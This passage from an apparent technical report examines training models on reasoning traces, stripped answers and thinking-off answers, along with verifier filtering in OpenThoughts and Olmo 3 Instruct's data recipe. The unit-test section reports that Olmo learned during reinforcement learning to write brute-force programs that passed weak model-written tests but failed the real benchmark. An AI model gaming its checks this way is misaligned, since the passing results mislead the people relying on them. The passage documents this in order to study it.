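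Labels like these don't separate the two modes completely. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 to 140,000 think and no-think examples. More data made the no-think responses much shorter without much change in accuracy, but some reasoning still appeared in them. They recommend using a larger share of no-think examples and training in two phases.

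### The comparison that is still missing

Boizard and colleagues' two training sets differed in their answers as well as their form. The paper describes form as the only thing that varied, because one teacher answered the same prompts in both modes. But a Qwen3 model gets many more hard problems wrong with thinking off, as Qwen3-8B's AIME scores showed. A student trained on direct answers may therefore do worse because it never sees a trace, because more of its training answers are wrong, or both.

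Suppose the same student trains on three versions of one teacher's output. Write $S_{\text{full}}$ for its score with full traces, $S_{\text{strip}}$ for its score with stripped answers and $S_{\text{off}}$ for its score with thinking-off answers. Then

$$S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{off}} = (S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{strip}}) + (S_{\text{strip}} - S_{\text{off}})$$

*NaturalThoughts* measures the loss from stripping, $S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{strip}}$, which was 3.6 points. *Scale or Reason?* measures the whole difference, $S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{off}}$. Neither measures $S_{\text{strip}} - S_{\text{off}}$, the student's gain when its teacher thinks before answering and the builder then deletes the thinking. Subtracting one study's result from the other's wouldn't give this number, since the studies used different teachers, students and prompts. A builder needs it to decide whether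 generating the traces is worth the money.

That difference could be positive or negative. Thinking should make the answers more accurate, but Wang and colleagues' comparison of R1 with V3 is some evidence that it may also make them too terse.

*NaturalThoughts* also leaves open why its full-trace student did better, because that student both saw reasoning in training and wrote far more at test time. *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (2025) partly separates these explanations. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer both with and without thinking, then trained it further on reasoning examples only, and tested it with thinking off. The model scored 91.0% on GSM8K and 94.6% on MATH500, about as well as the two-mode model with thinking on, using roughly a third of the tokens. The paper concludes that the reasoning in the data, and not the content of the answers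 alone, improved the no-think mode. So some of the benefit of training on traces can remain when the student doesn't write one, although its answers were still long enough to include plenty of working.

As of late 2026, no published study seemed to have trained one student on stripped answers and another on thinking-off answers from the same teacher. *ThinkSwitch* (2026) comes close in some ways. It strips the traces from the answers of a model's thinking version, trains the direct-answering version on the stripped answers, then blends the two versions' weights. When the traces stayed in the training data, both versions got worse immediately and didn't recover. This supports stripping when the student has to answer directly, but the paper describes its ablations as stress tests, and they compare stripped answers with full traces, not with thinking-off answers.

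The experiment would need no new teacher data, because Boizard and colleagues have released both sets of responses to their prompts. Someone could delete the traces from the thinking-on set and train a third group of students on the remaining answers. Counting the tokens in the two sets of answers and checking how many of each are correct would help explain any difference.

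## OpenThoughts: when checking the answers helps

A teacher with thinking switched off makes more mistakes, which may be one reason Boizard and colleagues' students did worse when trained on direct answers. Checking every answer and deleting the wrong ones could help. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, tested several ways of doing this as part of more than 1,000 experiments for OpenThoughts, a project that builds open datasets for training reasoning models. In the end, they didn't filter the answers. But their data included the reasoning traces, and a wrong answer may do more damage in data without traces.

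### Five kinds of verifier

A verifier can reject right answers, which wastes data the builder has already generated, or accept wrong ones, which adds errors to the training set.

For mathematics, a program can extract the short answer and check whether it equals the reference answer, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. Such programs seldom accept a wrong answer, but they often fail to find or parse a right one. When Guha and colleagues tested one student model on MATH500 with two extraction programs, it scored 55.0% with one and 82.2% with the other. Most of the gap presumably comes from right answers that the stricter program couldn't parse.

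Unit tests check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing its output with the expected output. They catch errors a reader would miss, but only those that some test covers. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, by the developer who led the coding part of Olmo 3's post-training, describes this problem. A language model had written the tests, and their inputs were so small that slow, brute-force programs passed. During reinforcement learning, Olmo learned to write such programs, which then ran out of time on the benchmark LiveCodeBench.

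Tests can also be wrong. For Olmo 3, GPT-4.1 wrote a solution and a list of tests for each problem. If the solution passed fewer than 80% of the tests, the developer discarded the problem. Otherwise, the developer kept the solution and deleted any tests it had failed, assuming those tests were faulty. This keeps correct solutions that fail faulty tests, but if a failed test was correct, it also keeps a faulty solution and removes the test that caught the error.

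A language model can also judge whether an answer agrees with the reference. A model judge can recognize a right answer in unusual wording or notation, so it rejects fewer right answers than a program does. For one OpenThoughts dataset, a model judge kept 114,000 examples, while Math-Verify, a program for symbolic comparison, kept 83,000. The student trained on the judge's selection scored 44.0% on AIME 2025, and the one trained on Math-Verify's selection scored 22.7%. Some of that difference may come from the judge's selection being over a third larger.

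A judge's instructions can make it too lenient. Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason*, started with 300,000 mathematics questions and kept the 242,000 that both DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had answered correctly, according to a Qwen3 judge. They instructed the judge to pass a response with several solutions if one of them was right, so "3 or 5" would pass when the reference answer is 3. A judge without a reference has to work out the answer itself, so it is least reliable on the questions the teacher is most likely to get wrong.

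A majority vote among several samples, like the one in the 2024 experiment on prompting methods, needs no reference either, but it fails when the teacher keeps making the same mistake.

A reward model scores responses, usually after training on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. It can rate letters, advice and other responses that have no single right answer. But it learns what people like, so it can score a fluent wrong answer higher than a clumsy right one.

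### Matching the verifier to the task

Prime Intellect used four verifiers for the five tasks in SYNTHETIC-1:

| Task | Problems | Verifier | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 777,000 | Symbolic comparison | Equivalent result |
| Competition programming | 144,000 | Unit tests | 90% of tests |
| Changes to real software | 70,000 | Judge, comparing with the file after the real change | 90 points out of 100 |
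| Open science and technology questions | 313,000 | Judge, comparing with the most upvoted answer on Stack Exchange | 90 points out of 100 |
| Predicting a program's output | 61,000 | Exact comparison of text | Identical text |

Programs check answers to the tasks with a definite result, and a judge checks the two tasks where good answers can differ considerably. Those two also have the weakest references, because the most upvoted forum answer may be incomplete and the change a programmer made is only one of several that would have worked. A judge that sticks closely to such a reference will reject good alternatives.

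Prime Intellect also adapted the questions to the verifier. It used a model to turn multiple-choice mathematics questions into open ones, which are much harder to answer correctly by guessing. It removed questions that asked for proofs because no program could check them.

Removing questions that are hard to check may make the student worse. When Guha and colleagues removed the proofs from an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, the student's average score fell from 41.9% to 39.4%. This is only weak evidence that proofs are worth keeping, because most of the drop was in coding, where the new score had a standard error of 2.9 points, and the science score rose.

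### What filtering did in OpenThoughts

The OpenThoughts project initially checked DeepSeek-R1's answers to 173,000 questions and kept the 114,000 that passed as OpenThoughts-114k. Bespoke Labs, one of the organizations behind the project, reported that keeping the failed examples could harm a 32-billion-parameter student. Guha and colleagues later reported that a 32B student averaged 64.5% with checked data and 62.1% with unchecked data, but a 7B student did better with unchecked data, averaging 45.0% instead of 41.9%.

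The checked set was a third smaller, so the students' data differed in both quality and amount. The larger student did better with less data, which suggests that removing wrong answers helped it. The smaller student may simply have benefited from the extra examples.

In their experiments for a later dataset, OpenThoughts3, Guha and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed. R1 wrote 16 answers to each question, 63,200 in total. The researchers applied a filter and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the remaining examples. They did this separately for code, mathematics and science questions. The table gives each trained model's average score, in percent, on the same eight benchmarks.

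| Filter | Code questions | Maths questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with all 63,200 answers | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| Majority vote | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
| Judge without a reference | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| Text classifier | 42.3 | 40.7 | 36.8 |
| Shortest answers | 42.0 | 41.1 | 36.2 |
| Longest answers | 41.0 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| No long paragraphs | 30.3 | 38.0 | 35.9 |

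Only the majority vote and the judge were meant to select correct answers. GPT-4o-mini was used for both. For the vote, it picked out the responses that agreed with the majority, and as the judge, it decided whether a single response was correct. The text classifier was trained to distinguish R1's responses from GPT-4o-mini's, so it selected for style.

Guha and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't worth the loss of data, because no filter did clearly better than using everything. But the unfiltered set had twice as many examples, so the fair baseline is the random half. Against that baseline, the vote gained 1.5 points on code and the judge gained 0.9, but both did worse on mathematics and science.

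Differences this small may be noise, since the paper gives two average scores, 41.6% and 40.6%, for what seems to be the same set of R1's mathematics answers.

The verifiers were also weak. Neither the vote nor the judge used reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini is much weaker than R1, so many of its verdicts on hard questions must have been wrong. GPT-4o-mini was also the verifier in a separate test on code, where it wrote a unit test for each Python answer. A student trained on 16,000 examples that had gone through this check scored 36.0% on LiveCodeBench, while one trained on a random sample of the same size scored 38.5%. These experiments show that a poor verifier is not worth using, but they don't show what a good one would achieve.

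The final dataset, OpenThoughts3-1.2M, was built without filtering the answers. It contains 850,000 mathematics, 250,000 code and 100,000 science examples. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, generated 16 answers to each question. The version Guha and colleagues published at a conference in 2026 has the same recipe. A 7B student trained on this data scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

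Choosing better questions helped far more than choosing better answers. Guha and colleagues selected the mathematics questions to which GPT-4.1-mini wrote the longest responses, and the student's average rose from 35.2% with random questions to 41.9%. (In the *MegaScience* experiments on NaturalReasoning, selecting by length gave no such benefit.)

### What a wrong answer can teach

If filtering hurts, the examples it removes must be useful. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hint Tuning* while teaching a reasoning model to think less on easy problems. The model wrote new traces for 1,000 problems, and the researchers cut each trace back to the part that a non-reasoning model needed to find the answer. Of the 1,000 traces, 421 were correct. Training on all of them gave 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, compared with 43.3% and 33.3% when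 training on only the correct ones.

Fan, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the long, exploratory traces on hard problems, which the filter had mostly removed. The standard deviation of trace length was about 36,300 tokens in the full set and 8,300 among the correct traces.

The comparison has serious weaknesses, however. The full set was more than twice as large, and there was no random sample of 421 traces to compare with. Each competition has 30 problems, so the differences are two and six problems. The model had scored 73.3% on AIME 2025 before any training, so both students got worse on that test.

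Other studies disagree about how much correctness matters:

- *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that students learned more from a stronger model's traces than from human-written solutions, even when the traces ended in wrong answers.
- *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trained a 14B student on traces from a smaller model. It scored 53.53% with correct traces, 50.28% with incorrect ones and 50.02% with all of them.
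- *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) used traces for SQuAD-v2, a reading comprehension dataset, and tested students for social bias. Training on correct traces gave the best results, and training on incorrect ones was much worse.

Reading questions usually need few steps, so a wrong trace may contain little apart from the misreading. A wrong trace on a competition problem can contain pages of correct algebra before the mistake.

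### Whether this holds without the traces

In *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, the Olmo 3 developer reports that dropping programs that failed their tests could often hurt when the training data included long traces, but not when the data had the model output the answer directly.

A likely reason is that a wrong answer makes up a larger share of a short response than of a long one. The SFT loss is a sum over tokens, so if a teacher writes 5,000 tokens and goes wrong in the last 100, 98% of the tokens the student learns to predict are still sound. If the response is only the letter "C" and the right option is "B", the student learns only the error.

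The developer also suggests that filtering hurts because it removes the harder problems. That can't be the whole explanation, because filtering direct answers removes hard problems too. But the evidence is one developer's blog post, which covers only code and gives no scores or details of the experiments.

In the closest controlled test, by contrast, training on right answers worked only slightly better than training on wrong ones. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer 3,000 competition mathematics questions 16 times each with thinking switched off. They then trained separate student models on the 22,222 right responses and the 25,778 wrong ones. On five mathematics benchmarks, the students trained only on wrong responses reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right ones and made 94.7% of the improvement.

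The results were similar in other subjects. With the ordinary SFT loss, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 37.3% on general, science and coding questions after training on correct responses and 38.9% after training on wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 32.2% and 31.3%, respectively.

Yu, Liang and colleagues also tested the students on the questions they had trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base answered 13.1% of them correctly before training and 34.6% after training only on wrong responses to those questions. A student that had memorized the wrong answers would have got worse. The researchers conclude that students mostly learn how to work through a problem step by step, and that they can learn this even from responses with arithmetic mistakes.

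These responses had no reasoning trace, so they are direct answers in the Olmo developer's sense, but they still contained written steps. The wrong responses also came more often from hard questions, which may have offset some of the harm from their errors. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about training answers that give only a result.

The best evidence for very short answers is still the 2024 experiment by Yu, Xu and colleagues, in which filtering by majority vote improved the student's accuracy on the last-letter puzzles and the biased trivia questions. The result fits the Olmo developer's report, although the teacher was an ordinary chat model and the filter also changed the mix of questions. No published study seems to have trained students on right and wrong bare answers from the same reasoning model.

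Until someone does, a builder should probably check shorter answers more carefully, giving the most attention to option letters and single numbers and the least to full derivations.

### How a filter changes the mix of questions

Suppose a verifier passes a share $\alpha$ of the right answers and a share $\beta$ of the wrong ones, and the teacher is right with probability $c$. The share of pairs that the verifier keeps is

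$$k = \alpha c + \beta(1-c)$$

and the share of kept pairs that are right is

$$r = \frac{\alpha c}{\alpha c + \beta(1-c)}$$

A fairly good verifier might pass 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The dataset it checks might contain 1,000 of the teacher's answers to easy questions, 80% of them right, and 1,000 to hard questions, 20% of them right.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
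| Right answers kept | 760 | 190 |
| Wrong answers kept | 20 | 80 |
| Share of all answers kept | 78% | 27% |
| Share of kept answers that are right | 97% | 70% |

Hard questions fall from half of the dataset before filtering to 26% afterwards, and they account for 80 of the 100 wrong answers that remain. A builder who checked a random sample would find about 90% of the answers correct and might not notice that almost a third of the answers to hard questions are wrong.

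The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds:

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}$$

This verifier multiplies the odds of a right answer by 9.5, whatever the question. On easy questions, it turns odds of 4 to 1 into 38 to 1. On hard questions, the odds start at 1 to 4 and reach only about 2.4 to 1. To get 97% right answers on the hard questions as well, the verifier would have to pass fewer than 1% of wrong answers. And if the teacher can never solve a question, every answer that passes is wrong. (Errors in the reference answers make all of these figures worse.)

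Requiring two teachers to both answer correctly, as Shmidman and colleagues did, skews the set further towards easy questions, because a question is dropped if either teacher gets it wrong.

It is unclear how much this tilt harms the student. In *NaturalThoughts*, students learned somewhat more from questions on which two models disagreed than from those on which they agreed. But Yu, Liang and colleagues found that models improved substantially even when trained only on problems they could already solve almost every time. They also found that training on 500 questions with up to 128 answers each worked about as well as training on 16,000 questions with up to four each. Losing some hard or unusual questions may therefore do little harm when the answers contain worked steps. The loss may matter more when the answers have no steps, because the student can't learn a general way to work through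 problems from the easy questions.

Sampling several answers per question reduces the tilt. If the teacher makes 16 independent attempts at a hard question in the example, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1-0.27)^{16} \approx 99\%$$

A builder who keeps one passing answer per question would keep nearly all the hard questions, but about 30% of the answers to those questions would still be wrong. Keeping the most common result among the passing answers would remove many of these errors. On average, about three right answers and one wrong one would pass for each hard question, so the right result would usually be the most common unless the teacher kept making the same mistake.

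### Right results reached by the wrong route

A verifier that checks only the short answer doesn't check how the teacher reached it. In the pump example, suppose the teacher converts 18 cubic metres to 1,800 litres and also misreads the flow as 0.25 litres per second. Dividing gives 7,200 seconds, or two hours. The mistakes cancel out, so the verifier accepts the answer. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes a training method that likewise counts wrong traces that reach right answers the same as correct ones.

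The answer part determines what the student learns from such a pair. If it repeats the two wrong steps, the student learns a false conversion from an example that the builder has marked as correct, though a judge could catch this by reading the steps. If the answer part gives only "2 hours", the pair is correct and the faulty reasoning does no direct harm, but no one can tell from the pair that the teacher reached the answer by luck.

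Lucky guesses can be common in multiple-choice data. Suppose a teacher knows the answer to 40% of questions with four options and guesses at random on the rest. It will be right 55% of the time, and 27% of the answers that pass the check will be guesses. The trace might have shown the teacher eliminating one option and picking among the others, but once the builder deletes the trace, a guess looks the same as a worked-out answer.

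Some answer parts also contain an explanation that the teacher didn't use to reach its answer. The teacher may settle on a result because one of the options looks familiar, then write a neat derivation of it. Only the trace could show that the derivation came afterwards, and it isn't reliable evidence, because a trace doesn't always show what led a model to its answer.

Builders can avoid part of this problem by removing the trace from the training file but keeping it elsewhere. Prime Intellect published all two million raw responses, including those its verifiers rejected. Bespoke Labs released the 173,000 unfiltered OpenThoughts examples and added the reference solutions and test cases to the filtered set. Anyone with a better verifier can now repeat the filtering without paying for new answers.

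Storing the responses costs little by comparison. Shmidman and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's responses to math problems averaged about 15,500 tokens. At roughly four characters per token, a million such responses would take up about 62 gigabytes before compression.

If the traces are available, a builder can have a judge look in them for guesses, errors that cancel out and doubts about the question, or check whether the trace and the answer part give the same result. The check against the reference should still use only the answer part, because a judge that also reads the trace may find the right result among the attempts that the teacher rejected and pass a pair whose stated answer is wrong.

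If the provider withholds the reasoning trace, the builder can check for guessing by asking the teacher the same question several times. Guessed answers will often differ, but a teacher that always guesses the same option would still pass.

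## Olmo 3 Instruct: stripped data in a fully documented model

NVIDIA's reports on its Nemotron models give the share of examples whose reasoning was removed, but few details about where those examples came from. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, publishes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo models, so anyone can follow such examples from their sources to the finished model.

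Olmo 3 has 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions. Each size has a Think model, which writes a reasoning trace, and an Instruct model, which answers directly. Ai2 argues in *Olmo 3* that people mostly ask models for advice and information, which may not need long reasoning, and that quick replies matter more for such requests. Ai2 trained the Instruct models first with SFT, where it used the answers with the reasoning removed, then with preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

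### What is in the mixture

The SFT data, called Dolci Instruct SFT, has 2,152,112 examples:

| Type of example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning | 470,454 | 21.9% |
| Chat and instruction following | 446,371 | 20.7% |
| Coding | 328,614 | 15.3% |
| Mathematics | 269,937 | 12.5% |
| Tool use | 227,579 | 10.6% |
| Safety | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Science | 103,825 | 4.8% |
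| Multilingual | 99,987 | 4.6% |
| Other | 95,050 | 4.4% |

All but 4,557 of the science examples come from OpenThoughts3. These 99,268 examples make up 4.6% of the mixture. Ai2 deleted their reasoning traces and the special tokens around them, and kept the questions and answers. Ai2 mentions them only as one instance of data that originally had traces, so the total number of stripped examples may be higher.

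Many of the other answers came from models that don't write a separate reasoning trace. Ai2 replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1, and reused older collections such as OpenMathInstruct-2.

### Where the science questions came from

For OpenThoughts3, Guha and colleagues tested 14 sources of science questions by training a student model on each, and kept two of the best: the physics forum on Stack Exchange, with about 547,000 questions written by people, and 46,200 questions from organic chemistry textbooks and similar PDFs. The science portion of Olmo's stripped data is therefore mostly physics and organic chemistry.

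To produce the chemistry questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite converted the PDFs to text, and GPT-4o-mini extracted questions and solutions from each page. GPT-4o-mini then added any context that a question lacked, and discarded questions that still depended on a missing figure or passage or were not about chemistry.

Guha and colleagues selected questions from the two sources, keeping those to which GPT-4.1-mini gave the longest responses, then removed exact duplicates. QwQ-32B answered each remaining question 16 times, so the 100,000 science examples in OpenThoughts3 cover only about 6,250 different questions. Ai2 kept the repetitions, so Olmo's count of 99,268 is also a count of answers.

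Nobody checked whether these answers were right. Guha and colleagues had decided against filtering answers, and Ai2's accuracy checks covered code, mathematics and instruction-following data but not this dataset. QwQ-32B scored 65.0% on GPQA-Diamond, so it probably got a fair number of the harder questions wrong. The textbook extraction had produced solutions to some questions, which a verifier could have used as reference answers.

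Guha and colleagues made all of these choices by training student models on full traces, so the best choices for stripped answers may differ. In particular, unchecked errors may do more harm without traces, as the Olmo 3 developer reported for code.

### Filtering before stripping

Ai2 ran most of its filters while the traces were still attached. QwQ-32B had originally stopped at 16,000 tokens, which cut some responses off mid-thought. Ai2 generated those again with a limit of 32,000 tokens and discarded any that were still incomplete. Other filters removed:

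- responses that repeated a sentence or paragraph at least ten times, or a phrase at least 50 times;
- responses in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese;
- text that mentioned other model developers or a training cutoff date;
- examples with non-commercial or unclear licences.

The check for incomplete or empty responses removed 3.22% of the regenerated OpenThoughts3 data, which also includes mathematics and code. The language filter removed 0.04%, and the repetition filter less than 0.01%. In total, filtering removed fewer than 1% of the science examples.

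The order matters because some faults appear only in the trace. A reasoning model can repeat itself for pages and then give a normal answer, and the repetition filter can't detect this once the builder has deleted the trace.

Ai2 also decontaminated the data by removing training examples that matched at least half of the eight-token runs in a test question. It ignored common phrases and strings of mathematical symbols that had caused false matches. Like the other word-matching methods, this can miss a reworded test question.

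### What the science examples added

Ai2 tested each type of data by adding it to a base mixture of 100,000 examples and training the older OLMo 2 on the result. Adding science data raised the average over eight benchmarks only from 29.0% to 29.4%. Scores rose by 3.4 points on MMLU, 2.9 on GPQA and 4.8 on GSM8K, but fell by 4.2 on BigBenchHard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, and 4.4 on IFEval.

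The GPQA gain is weak evidence that the student learned science. The student's score rose from 25.2%, about what guessing would give, to 28.1%, and adding multilingual data gave the same score. The MMLU gain is more convincing, because science data raised that score more than any other type of data did. The test doesn't show what the traces would have added, since Ai2 didn't report results for science data that included them.

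### Training on traces first

Ai2 did use traces to train the Instruct model, but in an earlier stage. It started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, already trained on about 2.27 million full-trace examples, and trained that checkpoint further on the instruct mixture. To test the effect of the thinking stage, Ai2 compared two intermediate 7B models, one with the stage and one without. The table gives their scores in percent.

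| Benchmark | Instruct data only | Traces first, then instruct data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 60.3 | 65.9 | 5.6 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 63.8 | 68.7 | 4.9 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 34.4 | 4.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.0 | 17.1 | 4.1 |
| IFEval | 81.0 | 84.7 | 3.7 |
| OMEGA (hard mathematics) | 8.6 | 12.2 | 3.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 91.1 | 3.5 |
| MBPP (Python) | 54.1 | 57.1 | 3.0 |
| BigBenchHard | 46.5 | 46.6 | 0.1 |
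| AlpacaEval (chat) | 27.0 | 27.1 | 0.1 |

Ai2 reports averages of 44.5 and 47.8. The ten scores average 47.2 and 50.5, perhaps because the reported averages include other benchmarks, but the gap is 3.3 points in both cases.

According to Ai2, the thinking stage barely changed the average length of the model's answers, which were succinct and contained no leftover reasoning. The last stage of training seems to determine the form of the answers, since Boizard and colleagues' student models, which were trained on reasoning traces last, wrote long responses.

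This suggests that training on reasoning traces can help a model that will later answer without them. In the first stage, the student learns to predict each step of a long solution, including the choice of method and the checks. This training changes the same weights that later produce the short answers. The second stage teaches the model to write less, but it may still choose better steps than a model trained only on finished answers. The gains were mostly in mathematics, code and science, where the choice of steps should matter, and there was almost no gain in chat.

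BigBenchHard doesn't fit, since it also tests reasoning. The Instruct model's style of answering may have lowered its score. The released 7B Think model scored 84.1% after SFT, while the Instruct model trained from it scored 51.0%. In a later test of preference tuning, adding pairs of answers ranked by a GPT model raised the score from 49.5% to 66.9%. Such a large jump from a change in preference data suggests that the model could already do many of these tasks but answered them badly.

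#### The effect of extra training

The model with the thinking stage also trained on far more tokens. Ai2 reports 45.4 billion tokens for the 7B Think model's SFT stage and 3.4 billion for the Instruct model's. If the test used similar amounts, the model that went through both stages trained on about 14 times as many tokens as the model that skipped the thinking stage. The two mixtures contain similar numbers of examples, so most of the difference comes from the length of the reasoning traces.

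The first stage also introduced new questions, including about 750,000 mathematics examples from OpenThoughts3, with up to 16 answers per question. Another 359,000 or so examples involved following precise instructions, and these could explain the 3.7-point gain on IFEval without any contribution from the traces.

A better control would be to remove the traces from the Think data and train the first stage on the remaining questions and answers. If the resulting model did as well as the one trained with traces, the gain would come from the extra questions and answers. If it did worse, the traces would probably explain the gain, although the two models would also have trained on different amounts of text. Ai2 has published the data needed for this test but didn't report running it.

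Whatever the explanation, the choice was easy for Ai2 because it had already trained the Think model and could reuse the checkpoint. A builder who wanted only a direct-answering model would have to train on those 45.4 billion tokens to gain about three points.

Most of the first stage's gains in the model's scores also disappeared. The released 7B Think model scored 57.6% on AIME 2025 after SFT, while the Instruct model scored 7.2% after its own SFT stage. The Think model could write up to 32,768 tokens of reasoning and answer per problem, but the Instruct model had learned to answer briefly.

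### What SFT left undone

The later stages recovered much of this ability, especially in the 32B model. The table gives its scores in percent after each stage.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
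| BigBenchHard | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| GPQA | 41.3 | 47.9 | 48.6 |
| MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

SFT brought the model close to its final scores for general knowledge, instruction following and safety, but left it far below its final score on difficult mathematics. The model later gained 49.7 points on AIME 2025, 15.1 from preference tuning and 34.6 from reinforcement learning.

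Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Ai2 took many of the better answers from Qwen3-32B and the worse ones from Qwen3-0.6B, a far smaller model. It turned thinking off for both, so the Instruct model learned from stripped answers in the first stage and from answers generated without thinking in this one.

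The pairs worked better when their two answers differed more in quality. When Ai2 used better models to write the answers in the GPT-ranked pairs, the tuned model did no better than with the old OLMo 2 pairs, apparently because both answers were now good. Including weak models and choosing the worst answer as the rejected one raised the average from 55.4% to 57.4%. Combining these pairs with the Qwen3 pairs gave 60.4%.

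In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and verifiers or a judge model score them. So the model can also learn from failed attempts, which a file of finished answers doesn't contain. During this stage, the 32B model could write up to 16,000 tokens per response.

Some of the gain may come from longer answers. Ai2 notes that AIME and MATH scores rise with response length, and it considered length when choosing the final model. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* attributes much of the gain from similar training to thinking that moved into the answer. If that happened here, the Instruct model solves hard problems partly by writing out the kind of work that stripping removed from its training data. Counting tokens per problem after each stage would show how much of this work it writes out.

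Even so, the final model is much better at answering directly than one would expect from SFT alone. It scores 57.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 21.3% for Qwen3-32B with thinking off and 78.1% for Olmo 3.1 Think.

### Licences and terms of use

Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* lists an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, but describes the model as intended for research and education. It lists the Think and Instruct datasets for the SFT stage but not the teacher models that wrote their answers. It also names the 7B version of the Think data, which may be left over from the smaller model's card.

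The teacher of the science answers is QwQ-32B, but a reader has to go from the card to *Olmo 3* and then to the OpenThoughts paper to find this out. Its Apache 2.0 licence poses little difficulty. The licensing of the questions is more complicated, because Stack Exchange posts have a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and requires adapted versions to carry the same licence. Guha and colleagues also list 21 chemistry books, 16 of them marked "all rights reserved".

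Ai2's filter for non-commercial and unclear licences can't have removed many of the textbook questions, because nearly all of the 100,000 science examples remained. Ai2 may have checked the licence of each dataset but not those of its sources. The licence on the finished model doesn't settle whether copyright covers exercises that a model has extracted and reworded.

The answers from GPT-4.1 have the opposite problem, because the restrictions come from the teacher's provider, OpenAI. Its *Business terms* prohibit customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. The *Services Agreement* has the same rule "except for a Permitted Exception", and the *Europe Terms of Use* also prohibit using output to develop competing models. It isn't clear whether a free research model competes with OpenAI, or what the terms mean for someone who downloads the finished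 dataset and never agreed to them.

Other researchers already reuse the data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI in pretraining affects a model's behaviour, followed Ai2's recipe for SFT and preference tuning. The paper reproduces the list of datasets and credits the science examples to Guha and colleagues, but the list has no column for the teacher or the licence, details that are easy to lose when someone copies a mixture.

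### What a later user cannot reconstruct

Someone who has only the stripped file can't rerun the filters that need a trace, or use the length of the teacher's thinking to estimate a question's difficulty. Running the teacher again doesn't bring the original trace back, because sampling is random. The traces that could have led to a given answer follow the distribution

$$p(T \mid Q, A) = \frac{p(T \mid Q)\, p(A \mid Q, T)}{p(A \mid Q)}$$

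A user could sample exactly from the teacher's possible reasoning traces for a given answer by rerunning the teacher until it wrote the same answer word for word, but this is hopeless for an answer of several hundred tokens. It is feasible to keep any run that reaches the same short answer, but its trace is only a plausible substitute for the original. Both methods require the same version of the teacher, which a commercial provider may withdraw.

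The original versions of Olmo's science examples probably still exist. The 32B Think mixture also contains exactly 99,268 science examples from OpenThoughts3, with their traces, so these are almost certainly the same ones. A user could match the two files, but would need to compare the answers as well as the questions, because each question has up to 16 answers.

Ai2's tool-use data includes about 6,600 records from an agent that Ai2 had answer questions by searching the web. The agent was based on GPT-5, a reasoning model. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's raw reasoning, so Ai2 never had it to publish.

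## Reasoning models that stop reasoning after training on bare answers

Ai2 wanted Olmo 3 Instruct to stop writing traces, so it trained the Think model's checkpoint on data without them. A company that fine-tunes a reasoning model on its own chemistry questions usually wants a model that knows more chemistry and still reasons, but its data seldom contains traces either. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* shows that such training can remove the reasoning while the answers improve. (The answers don't always improve, since Boizard and colleagues saw no gain from direct-answer training after reasoning training.)

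### Better answers without traces

The researchers fine-tuned four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B and Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. The training set had 2,674 chemistry questions from SciKnowEval, a science benchmark. Each answer contained an explanation and a final result but no reasoning trace, so the data resembled stripped data with fairly full answers. Training ran for three epochs and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

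Every 100 steps, the researchers tested the models on 256 questions each from chemistry, GSM8K and a set of Python tasks. They measured accuracy and the valid reasoning rate, and sorted the outputs without a valid trace into those with an empty trace, no trace or an unfinished trace. They also calculated accuracy on only the outputs with valid traces, to distinguish a model that reasons badly from one that no longer reasons.

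The table gives percentages before and after training, using each model's default format for data without traces.

| Model | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry valid traces | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K valid traces |
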